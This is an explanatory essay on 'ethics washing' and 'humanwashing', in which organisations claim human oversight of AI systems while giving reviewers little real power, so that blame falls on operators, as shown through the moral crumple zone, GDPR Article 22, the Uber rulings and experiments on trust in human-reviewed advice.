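# AI ethics washing: how the appearance of human control shifts accountability onto users

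## What ethics washing through human oversight means

Ethics washing is the practice of presenting conduct as ethical to win trust or avoid regulation, without accepting the constraints that this implies. An organisation can do this with artificial intelligence (AI) by stating that a human supervises its system while giving that person little power to change what the system does. If the system then causes harm, that person is the most visible party to blame, and the organisation that built or chose to use the system may face less scrutiny. Researchers in law, philosophy, anthropology and computer science have described parts of this process under different names.

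Suppose a city housing office buys software that scores applications for rent support. A clerk must confirm 400 of its recommendations in every eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each one. The office tells applicants that a trained member of staff reviews every decision. The software misreads a man's income, the clerk confirms the rejection along with the rest, and the man loses his flat. After a local newspaper reports the story, the office disciplines the clerk for careless review and keeps using the software.

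The company that wrote the software is the *developer*, the organisation that builds or sells an AI system. The housing office is the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own work or services. The clerk is the *operator*, the person whose job is to supervise the system or act on its output. The applicant is the *affected person*. He may also be a *user*, someone who uses an AI product and is told by the provider to check or approve what it does. If he filled in his form using the office's chatbot, which displayed a notice asking him to check its answers, the office can blame him as well as the clerk for a mistake.

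Oversight is *effective* when a person can notice errors and change outcomes, and does so. It is *performative* when it exists on paper or on screen but changes few or no outcomes. The clerk's review looks performative, but we can't be sure from the story alone. If she had overturned thirty wrong rejections that week, her work would have had some effect despite the pace.

### Ethics washing and its critics

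The term "ethics washing" follows the pattern of "greenwashing", which Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for false claims of environmental virtue. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited the term to Chris Marsden, who spoke at a conference in Cambridge in May of that year. Wagner complained that companies and governments had begun to treat ethics as an easy alternative to law. He described a conference panel at which a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. By Wagner's account, she accepted no responsibility for the company having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

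Wagner found a similar weakness in public bodies. The European Commission planned to base voluntary ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and he asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. Nobody can go to court over a right that appears only in an ethical guideline. He therefore proposed six minimum criteria for "thick" as opposed to "thin" ethics: (1) outside stakeholders take part early and regularly; (2) an independent external body provides oversight; (3) the organisation explains why it made its decisions; (4) it keeps a stable list of standards and can justify the selection; (5) ethics does not replace fundamental or human rights; and (6) the organisation states what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. The housing office would fail several of these, since nobody outside it can find out how often the clerk disagrees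 with the software or what happens when she does.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the Commission's guidelines, reached a harsher judgment. In slides for a European Parliament panel, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company representatives among the group's 52 members, alongside 19 academics and 10 people from civil society. Only four members were philosophers. He defined ethics washing as organising and cultivating ethical debates in order to delay, avoid, deter or replace regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports his view that the longer the debate lasts, the longer a company has before laws disrupt its business. His main evidence was that the guidelines no longer contained any "red lines", meaning uses of AI ruled out without exception.

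In an April 2019 article, which survives in extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy, but also called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The two judgments are compatible, because a text can be better than its rivals and still serve to postpone binding rules. However, the EU adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so the guidelines did not prevent regulation in this case.

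Accusations of ethics washing can also go too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that ethics washing by technology companies was increasing, but saw a growing tendency towards the opposite error, "ethics bashing", in which critics equate ethics with companies' boards and self-regulation schemes and so dismiss moral philosophy as a whole. Bietti identified three misunderstandings behind it. Critics treat philosophy as a communications strategy that covers up bad behaviour, assume that people must choose between it and political representation and organising, or dismiss it as too abstract for problems that need practical answers. She regards ethics as a mode of inquiry that people can use to question any arrangement, including a company's ethics board. Similarly, some organisations may use human reviewers only for show, but critics who conclude that review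 is worthless would give up a safeguard that can work.

Ethics washing also differs from *AI washing*, in which a company exaggerates how much AI its product contains or how much the AI does, usually to attract customers or investors. An organisation that overstates its human oversight exaggerates the role of people instead. A company can do both, for example by telling investors that its software makes the decisions while telling regulators that its staff make them.

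### Humanwashing and the metaphor of the loop

The usual phrase for human oversight is *human in the loop*: a person takes part in individual decisions of an automated system while it is in use. A *human on the loop* watches the system and may intervene, but the system proceeds without any action on their part. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that developers, regulators and commentators now use the first phrase to imply safety without explaining what the human does. They call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, because the language puts a system in the best possible light and leaves out uncomfortable facts about it. (Some writers on robotics use the same word for something else, the practice of making machines seem human in order to mislead people about what they can do.)

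Wilson and colleagues suggest that anyone who meets the phrase ask whether the human takes part while the system is learning or while it is making decisions about people. If the latter, they suggest asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. They conclude that the claim is likely to be humanwashing if the human has "no evident effect" on decisions. This is likely rather than certain because an effect can exist without being evident, especially if the deployer never publishes its *override rate*, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers reject or change. The test is therefore better at showing that a claim lacks support than at showing that it is false.

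The loop metaphor comes from engineering. In a remotely operated machine, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors or other actuators, and the result changes what the sensors detect next, which makes the circuit a literal loop. The engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues drew such a *control loop* and extended it to include a human supervisor, who could monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

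In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means something much weaker. People keep a colleague in the loop by copying them into messages, normally without expecting them to act. The clerk in the housing office is certainly in this kind of loop, an *information loop*, because she sees every recommendation. But an applicant who reads that a human is in the loop will probably assume that the clerk is in control. Because the phrase covers both situations, the applicant can be mistaken even if the organisation says nothing untrue.

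Wilson and colleagues go further and argue that systems for decisions about people usually contain no loop. Data about an applicant come from many sources, and nothing routinely carries the decision back to those sources. This part of the argument is less persuasive as a criticism of oversight, because an appeals officer who can reverse a refusal has real control over the outcome whether or not the system forms a loop. The criticism rests mainly on the distinction between being informed and being in control, which does not depend on the loop metaphor.

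Some evidence suggests that the presence of a human guarantees little. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI working together performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Wilson and colleagues' own paper is an argument about language, and they have not surveyed how often reviewers in real workplaces override AI systems. They note that some European rules apply only where no human takes part in a decision, which gives organisations a reason to name a human participant.

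### Appearing to be in the loop and being in it

A person who seems to control an automated system may have no control over it, and the reverse also happens. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) set out the possibilities in a two-by-two table. One dimension is whether a human is "in the loop", meaning that the person has meaningful influence over particular cases, which can extend to overriding the machine. People who only designed or trained the system do not count. The other dimension is whether a human appears, from the outside, to have such influence.

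| | A human is in the loop | No human is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be in the loop** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the aid of imaging technology | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk refuses to register a car over a technicality and has no authority to make an exception |
| **No human appears to be in the loop** | *Faux automation*: customers of Expensify, an app for expense reports, believed that software was reading receipts that contract workers were typing in | *Full automation*: a lottery allocates a benefit by chance, and everyone knows it |

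The term "skeuomorphic" comes from design, where a skeuomorph is a feature that once had a function and now serves as ornament, such as the shutter click of a phone camera that has no shutter. In the paper's example of vehicle registration, a real employee serves as the ornament. A driver whose insurance card is in the wrong format sees a clerk at the counter and thinks a good argument might help. The clerk can only repeat the rule, so the driver loses time and may also lose the chance to look for someone who could change the decision.

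Humanwashing falls in this cell of the table, and AI washing in the one diagonally opposite. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' most extreme example of faux automation is Theranos, which claimed its machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood while its technicians secretly used standard equipment bought from competitors. Duplex, a Google assistant that made telephone bookings, belonged in both cells. In early demonstrations it did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Google later admitted that humans had started about 25 percent of the calls and stepped into about 15 percent of those that began automatically.

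It is sometimes acceptable to involve a person who has no authority over an automated decision. Many people would rather hear a grave diagnosis from a person, even one who had no part in reaching it, and Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that this can be a good reason to keep someone there. It is harmful when others believe that the person can intervene. Wagner called such a person "a human fig-leaf for automated decisions" in a later article that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote.

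The table simplifies, as the paper acknowledges. Influence comes in degrees, and observers may correctly see that a human is involved but misjudge what that person can do. The housing clerk is a borderline case, since she has the formal power to refuse but very little time to use it. The table also takes the standpoint of the person at the counter. It was not designed to explain what happens to the clerk after a disaster, although one of the paper's examples points that way. In two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots, who appeared to be the humans in the loop, tried and failed to override the aircraft's software and were among those killed.

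### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist then at the research institute Data & Society, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure in an automated system over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), a later paper on public administration, people in a moral crumple zone fear punishment as properly accountable people do, but lack their room for discretion.

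Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not help because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a separate tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

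Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she focuses on what the public explanation left out. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to stop the reactor, and they had directed workers to test valves in ways that saved time and money. Yet within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission on the accident did find systemic problems. It also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident, but it did not count designing a control room without a water gauge as one of those failures.

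Thirty years later, Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable speed the autopilot could not work, and the aircraft switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. This was a *handoff*, the moment at which an automated system passes control to a human. One of the junior pilots, probably in panic, pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but the controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing, and for a while one pushed forward as the other pulled back. Once the angle of the wings became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action set off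 the alarm. Four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators named several causes, among them the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training. American news reports led with the pilots, and typically mentioned further down that Airbus had recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish finds the same focus on the pilot in the rules for certifying autopilots, which treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Certification does not cover failures in the exchange between pilot and machine. When one occurs, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the malfunction can only be attributed to the pilot.

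On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reported. The court called the crash a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with known risks, including sensor icing and poor pilot training. It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding errors of imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Airbus said it would appeal the conviction, as Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) noted.

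The conviction supports Elish's reading of the causes but also shows the limits of her concept. She wrote about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, and set legal liability aside, though she expected those perceptions to influence formal judgments through news coverage and accident reports. In this case, after seventeen years, a court moved further from the early headlines than the investigators had.

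Moral crumple zones do not form after every accident, as Elish shows with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. In six known accidents, it gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* reported a "Computer Mistake". The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, apart from patients' complaints of pain. People seem more likely to blame an operator when the accident is sudden and public, and when the operator could see enough of the problem that, in hindsight, it seems they should have stopped it.

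That description fits many jobs in which people now check AI output. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a medicine the patient should not take. The nurse, who has become the human in the loop, is blamed for not catching the mistake. Elish extended the idea to self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and how people wrote about them. Establishing whether people in general assign blame this way takes experiments.

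### Why misplaced blame does not prove intent

Elish writes that a human may come to bear responsibility for a failure "accidentally or intentionally". It could happen accidentally if one team designs a control panel, a regulator writes a certification rule some years later, managers cut the training budget, and a reporter on a deadline has the name of one person who pressed the wrong button. The operator could then take the blame without anyone having planned it. Elish's account of Three Mile Island includes cost-cutting and poor design, but no evidence that anyone put the operators in the control room to shield others from blame.

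Ethics washing is a stronger charge because its definition includes purpose. The companies Metzinger describes cultivate debate *in order to* delay regulation. A critic who sees an operator take the blame for a system's failure has reason to look further, but has not yet shown ethics washing. That requires evidence of what the organisation knew and what it went on claiming. The charge would be hard to answer if the managers of the housing office had figures showing that clerks almost never changed a decision and continued to advertise human review, but it would be unfair if they sincerely believed the clerk was a safeguard. In either case, the applicant has lost his flat, and the clerk needs more time, better information and the authority to say no in order to do her job properly.

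The events tend to follow the same order, whether or not anyone intends them to. An organisation claims that a human controls its AI system, but gives that person, who may be an employee or a customer, too little power to control much. When the system fails, the nearest human is blamed, and the organisation and its product keep their standing. The sequence can stop at any point. In the Therac-25 case, blame fell on the manufacturer instead. In the case of flight 447, the sequence ran almost to the end, and Airbus and Air France were not criminally convicted over the crash until 2026.

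## Why organisations gain from a human who changes little

An organisation that pays for a human reviewer who rarely changes anything may have misjudged what the reviewer can do, but it can also benefit from the arrangement. Several laws impose their strictest duties only on decisions that a machine makes alone, so adding a reviewer can exempt a system from those duties. Customers and staff also accept automated advice more readily when a person is involved, whether or not that person improves it.

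### The European rule on "solely" automated decisions

The best-known of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also tell people that it automates decisions and give them meaningful information about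 the logic involved.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If the housing office's software rejected applicants by itself, the office would probably need a law that authorised it to do so and laid down safeguards for applicants. The office needs neither if the clerk's confirmation counts as human involvement, because Article 22 then does not apply.

The office would still have other duties because, as the CJEU noted, all use of personal data must follow the GDPR's general principles. One of these is accuracy, which the applicant could invoke after the software misread his income. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that people lose all GDPR protection once a human takes part in a decision. Lawyers disagree about how much other protection the applicant loses. Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam,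 describes an unresolved debate over whether the right to information about a system's logic covers every automated decision or only those under Article 22.

Regulators anticipated that organisations would add people for show. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 guidelines, quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

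The clerk has the authority, but 72 seconds is little time to consider all the relevant data about a household, so lawyers for either the office or the applicant could make a case. Seven years after the guidelines, the consultation paper acknowledged that there was still no full definition of meaningful intervention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) used a more demanding standard in a paper from the same year, defining meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. By that standard, the office would have to show that the clerk's reviews improve its decisions. But the EDPS adopted the definition only for that paper, so courts need not follow it.

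*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a decision involving two companies. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the case gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

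The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would struggle to get the score explained. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank generally did not have the information to explain it.

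This ruling blocks one use of a nominal human reviewer. The judges placed the decision at the moment when SCHUFA's system produced the score with no human present, so a later reviewer could not take the score outside Article 22. They did not ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read OQ's file. The judges set no threshold for "strongly", however, so a credit agency could argue that the ruling does not cover a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case out of five. They also stressed that the case involved three parties, which makes it less certain how their reasoning applies when one organisation both runs the software and employs the reviewer.

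### Uber's reviewers in court

Four Uber drivers tested the rule in court after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. Uber said that software first detected signs of fraud, a specialised team then investigated following internal protocols, and two members of the team had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

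The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's account of the case, three of the four drivers won on Article 22. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or heard their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an in-person interview before closing the account, which made human intervention plausible enough for the court. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes the judges' finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

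Both courts considered the same procedure, but the district court accepted Uber's description of it, while the appeal court asked what the employees had contributed. If a description is enough, a company can satisfy Article 22 with a written protocol and two signatures. The appeal court's approach is harder to satisfy, although a single interview was enough in the fourth driver's case. BDK Advokati's account does not suggest that Uber had to prove the interview could have changed the outcome.

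In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the April ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions that it found involved no human. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), lists temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The practices dated from 2018 to 2022, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated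 permanent deactivations, according to news coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

A review team costs little compared with a fine of that size, so other platforms now have a strong reason to hire one. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. A company that acts on that remark alone might hire people to click "confirm". The 2023 ruling suggests that this would not be enough, but drivers had to go through two courts to get that ruling.

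Human review is also impractical for some decisions. WIE International, a foundation that is suing Uber in the Netherlands, argues that the company also breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer the ride to. If the courts agree, Uber would have to rely on one of the article's exceptions, because it could hardly have a person consider every fare.

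### American rules that depend on human judgment

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but a state court, a city council and Congress have all made similar distinctions. In the court case, *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him as high risk. The trial judge referred to the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the rating denied him due process, because the tool's maker kept its method secret and he could not challenge the result.

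The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It ruled that judges may consider a risk score but may not let it determine the sentence, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to warn, among other things, that the method is secret and that some studies had raised questions about whether such tools rate minority offenders as riskier than they are. The judge's discretion therefore helped make a secret score acceptable. The court did not ask for evidence that judges actually depart from the scores, and a judge who was swayed by one could still list other reasons afterwards. However, a judge has far more independence, time and information than the clerk in the housing office, so the human here is not obviously powerless.

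New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must commission an independent audit for bias, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. However, the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", which the city's rules define narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, such as a recruiter's opinion. An employer could show recruiters the score next to each CV, tell them to weigh both, and conclude that it needs no audit. The employer makes this judgment itself and does not have to publish it.

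*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined how employers had responded. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion to make it exempt, or may be breaking the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. The 373 employers without a published audit are therefore only a rough upper limit on how many treated themselves as exempt because of their recruiters' role.

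Congress drew a comparable line for medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The act excludes some programs that advise doctors from the definition of a medical device, so their developers need not meet the Food and Drug Administration's device requirements. Among other conditions, the program must not analyse medical images, and it must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Unlike nominal review elsewhere, the review condition gives developers a good reason to show their sources and reasoning. But it concerns what the software makes possible and what its developer intends, so a program can still qualify if a busy doctor accepts its recommendation without opening the explanation.

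### A liability proposal that would have rewarded a nominal human

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output, so claimants would not have had to prove how the software worked. The proposal left out cases in which the system only gave advice and a human acted on it. The Commission reasoned that claimants could trace such harm to a person's conduct in the usual way.

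Wilson and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, argue that the exclusion encouraged companies to say that a system had a human in the loop without explaining what the human did. In the housing case, the man could easily prove that a clerk had confirmed his rejection. But to hold the office or the developer responsible for the software, he would have had to show, without the directive's help, why it misread his income. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so there is no evidence of how companies would have responded.

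### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argued against such rules in general in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, emphasise that officials keep their discretion, or call for meaningful human input. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, is a similar rule.) Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

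If Green is right, the policies fail to protect people and also do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed system that it could not otherwise defend by pointing out that an official reviews its output. When the system causes harm, the agency can blame the official. Green, as quoted by Wilson and colleagues, writes that the policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" and allow agencies "to shirk accountability". He would require agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

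*Loomis* fits the first part of this argument well, since the court accepted a score that the defendant could not examine, partly because a judge made the final decision. The Uber litigation fits less well, because the company pointed to its reviewers but the appeal court did not accept the excuse. A rule on human oversight lets an organisation avoid accountability only if the people who enforce it accept, without checking, the organisation's account of what its reviewers do.

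A weak check can add more mistakes than it removes, which weakens the natural reply to Green that a weak check is better than none. Suppose the housing software makes 20 mistakes in the 400 recommendations that the clerk sees each day. If she corrects two of them but wrongly changes three of the 380 correct recommendations, the office ends the day with 21 mistakes. At this error rate, a reviewer who catches a tenth of the mistakes makes things worse overall if she spoils even one per cent of the correct recommendations.

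But counting mistakes equally may be unfair to her. If she saves two families from wrongful rejection and approves three that do not quite qualify, many people would think the review worthwhile.

Green and his critics are also making different comparisons. His critics assume that the office will use the software in any case, so they compare 20 mistakes without the clerk to perhaps 18 with her. Green is concerned with whether the office would have adopted the software without the promise of human review. Suppose caseworkers made 15 mistakes in every 400 decisions before the software arrived, and the council agreed to replace them only because the office promised that review. The promise has then led to three more mistakes a day, even though the clerk corrects two and adds none. The right comparison depends on what each agency would have done without a reviewer, which a survey of policies cannot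 establish. Green's argument is therefore most convincing where the promise of review persuaded someone to approve the system. It gives no reason to remove a reviewer from a system that will stay in use anyway, unless she does more harm than good.

### What a human reviewer is worth commercially

An organisation also has to persuade people to use its system and act on the results, and even limited human control helps with this. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 participants in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status. Before each block of five predictions, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another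 person. The researchers matched the two sources closely and told participants that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. A randomly chosen 108 participants had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust them raised this by 7 percentage points and raised confidence in the submitted predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100. Yet those predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points instead of 17.4. Participants did engage with the task, changing 63% of the estimates, but they changed the worst estimates slightly less often than the others (60% against 64%) and by smaller amounts.

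The loss of accuracy is small, and the design partly explains it. Participants saw only the information that the model had used and received no feedback, so they had little chance of recognising its worst errors. A teacher who knew the student might have done better. "Uptake" also has a narrow meaning here, because participants chose between a model and another person's estimate and could not work without advice. Still, the result should interest sellers of such software, because people were more willing to choose the model and felt surer of the outcome when they could intervene, even though their interventions did not help. Sele and Chugunova cite a study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

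The people using the advice in that experiment could change it themselves, whereas a bank's customers receive advice that someone else has checked. Banks and investment firms already compete on human involvement. Vanguard, for example, offers access to human experts alongside its automated investment advice, while its competitor Wealthfront is fully automated. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested what difference a human makes to customers, working with a large German savings bank that was considering offering investments in personal loans as a new product.

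The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the model's risk rating. The bankers had the final say over the advice. Their final recommendations differed from the model's 30% of the time, so they affected what customers would hear. But their advice was not significantly more or less accurate than the model's.

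Research assistants then recruited customers at two of the bank's branches, and the analysis covered 130 of them. Each customer had €100 for each of ten loans and decided whether to invest it, once before receiving advice and once after. One group received the model's advice, and another received advice that bankers had produced with it. A third group received the bankers' advice without learning that AI was involved.

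On the four loans where the model and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% when a banker was involved. Over all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences in the advice and between customers. It was about 21 points for the riskier loans and not statistically significant for the safer ones. Hiding the AI's role made no significant difference, which suggests that the gap did not come from a belief that a banker and an AI work better together than either does alone.

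An online follow-up experiment, with 87 participants in the analysis, supports this. Everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants still followed it about 7 percentage points more often if a banker had worked on it. Among participants who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker's involvement increased what the researchers call emotional trust, or comfort in relying on the adviser. The researchers found no sign that people expected the banker to make the advice more accurate.

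The bank's customers benefited from this trust because the advice they followed was right for seven of the ten loans. The researchers estimate that involving a banker raised customers' final payoffs by about 45%. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoffs, which gives a lot of weight to people who ended up with almost nothing, so it does not mean that average earnings were 45% higher. It would be unfair to call this humanwashing, since the bankers had real authority over the advice and used it.

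The same trust could be harmful if the advice were bad. Yang and colleagues warn that customers may then rely on it too much because a human is involved, and they urge firms to keep monitoring its quality. A firm that does not monitor the advice can still expect the banker's name to persuade people, because the customers in these experiments did not need to believe that the banker had improved it.

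## How a reviewer's role can be set up to have no effect

The bankers in the German savings bank's experiment could change the model's advice, and often did. Other reviewers have the same formal role but far less influence over the result. Sometimes the software gives them no choice that affects it. Others have a real choice, but their employer gives them too little time or information to use it, or marks them down for disagreeing with the software. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics to separate the choices that affect a result from those that don't. Working conditions are harder to formalise, but leaked documents and court filings from two American health insurers describe them in some detail.

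### Questions that change the result

Computer scientists use *oracle machines* to study what a program could do if it had outside help. An oracle machine follows fixed instructions, but at certain points it writes a question on a special tape and pauses. The oracle, an outside source, replaces the question with an answer, and the machine continues. The machine's instructions don't specify how the oracle arrives at its answers.

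Chiodo and colleagues put a person in the oracle's place. The developer writes the machine, and the person supplies answers over which the developer has little or no influence. The person may be tired, mistaken or inconsistent from one day to the next. The model describes how much difference the person's answers could make, whether or not they are right.

A reviewer's answer may have no effect, because the machine might discard it or reach the same result by another path. Chiodo and colleagues therefore define a *real query* as a point where different answers send the computation down different branches that do not all have the same set of possible results. Suppose the housing clerk must enter a reason code with each rejection, and the software rejects the applicant whichever code she picks. The request for a code is not a real query. The power to halt the machine does not make a query real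 either, because halting it produces no result.

Whether a query is real can depend on the rest of the process. In one of the paper's examples, a machine tries to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. Learning that one of them is even doesn't rule out any sum. Once the machine also learns whether the other is even, it can determine whether the sum is even. Under the definition, only the second question is a real query, although it would have been useless without the first. An auditor who looks at a single screen from a reviewer's day therefore can't tell whether the answer typed there matters.

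### One car journey, three arrangements

Chiodo and colleagues sort human roles by the number of real queries the system makes to the person. *Trivial monitoring* involves no queries, and the person can only let the system proceed or stop it. *Endpoint action* involves exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result. *Involved interaction* involves several queries, often with no limit fixed in advance, and the answers shape what the machine does next. Endpoint action corresponds to a *many-one reduction* in the theory of computation, which solves a problem by putting one question to an oracle and returning the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a *Turing reduction*, which may put as many questions to the oracle as it needs.

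The main example is a route planner in a car. In the simplest version, the driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the planner displays one route. She can take it or ignore it, which is trivial monitoring. A better planner might display several routes, labelled the fastest, the most fuel-efficient, the most reliable and the one that passes petrol stations regularly. Her choice among them settles the route, so this is endpoint action.

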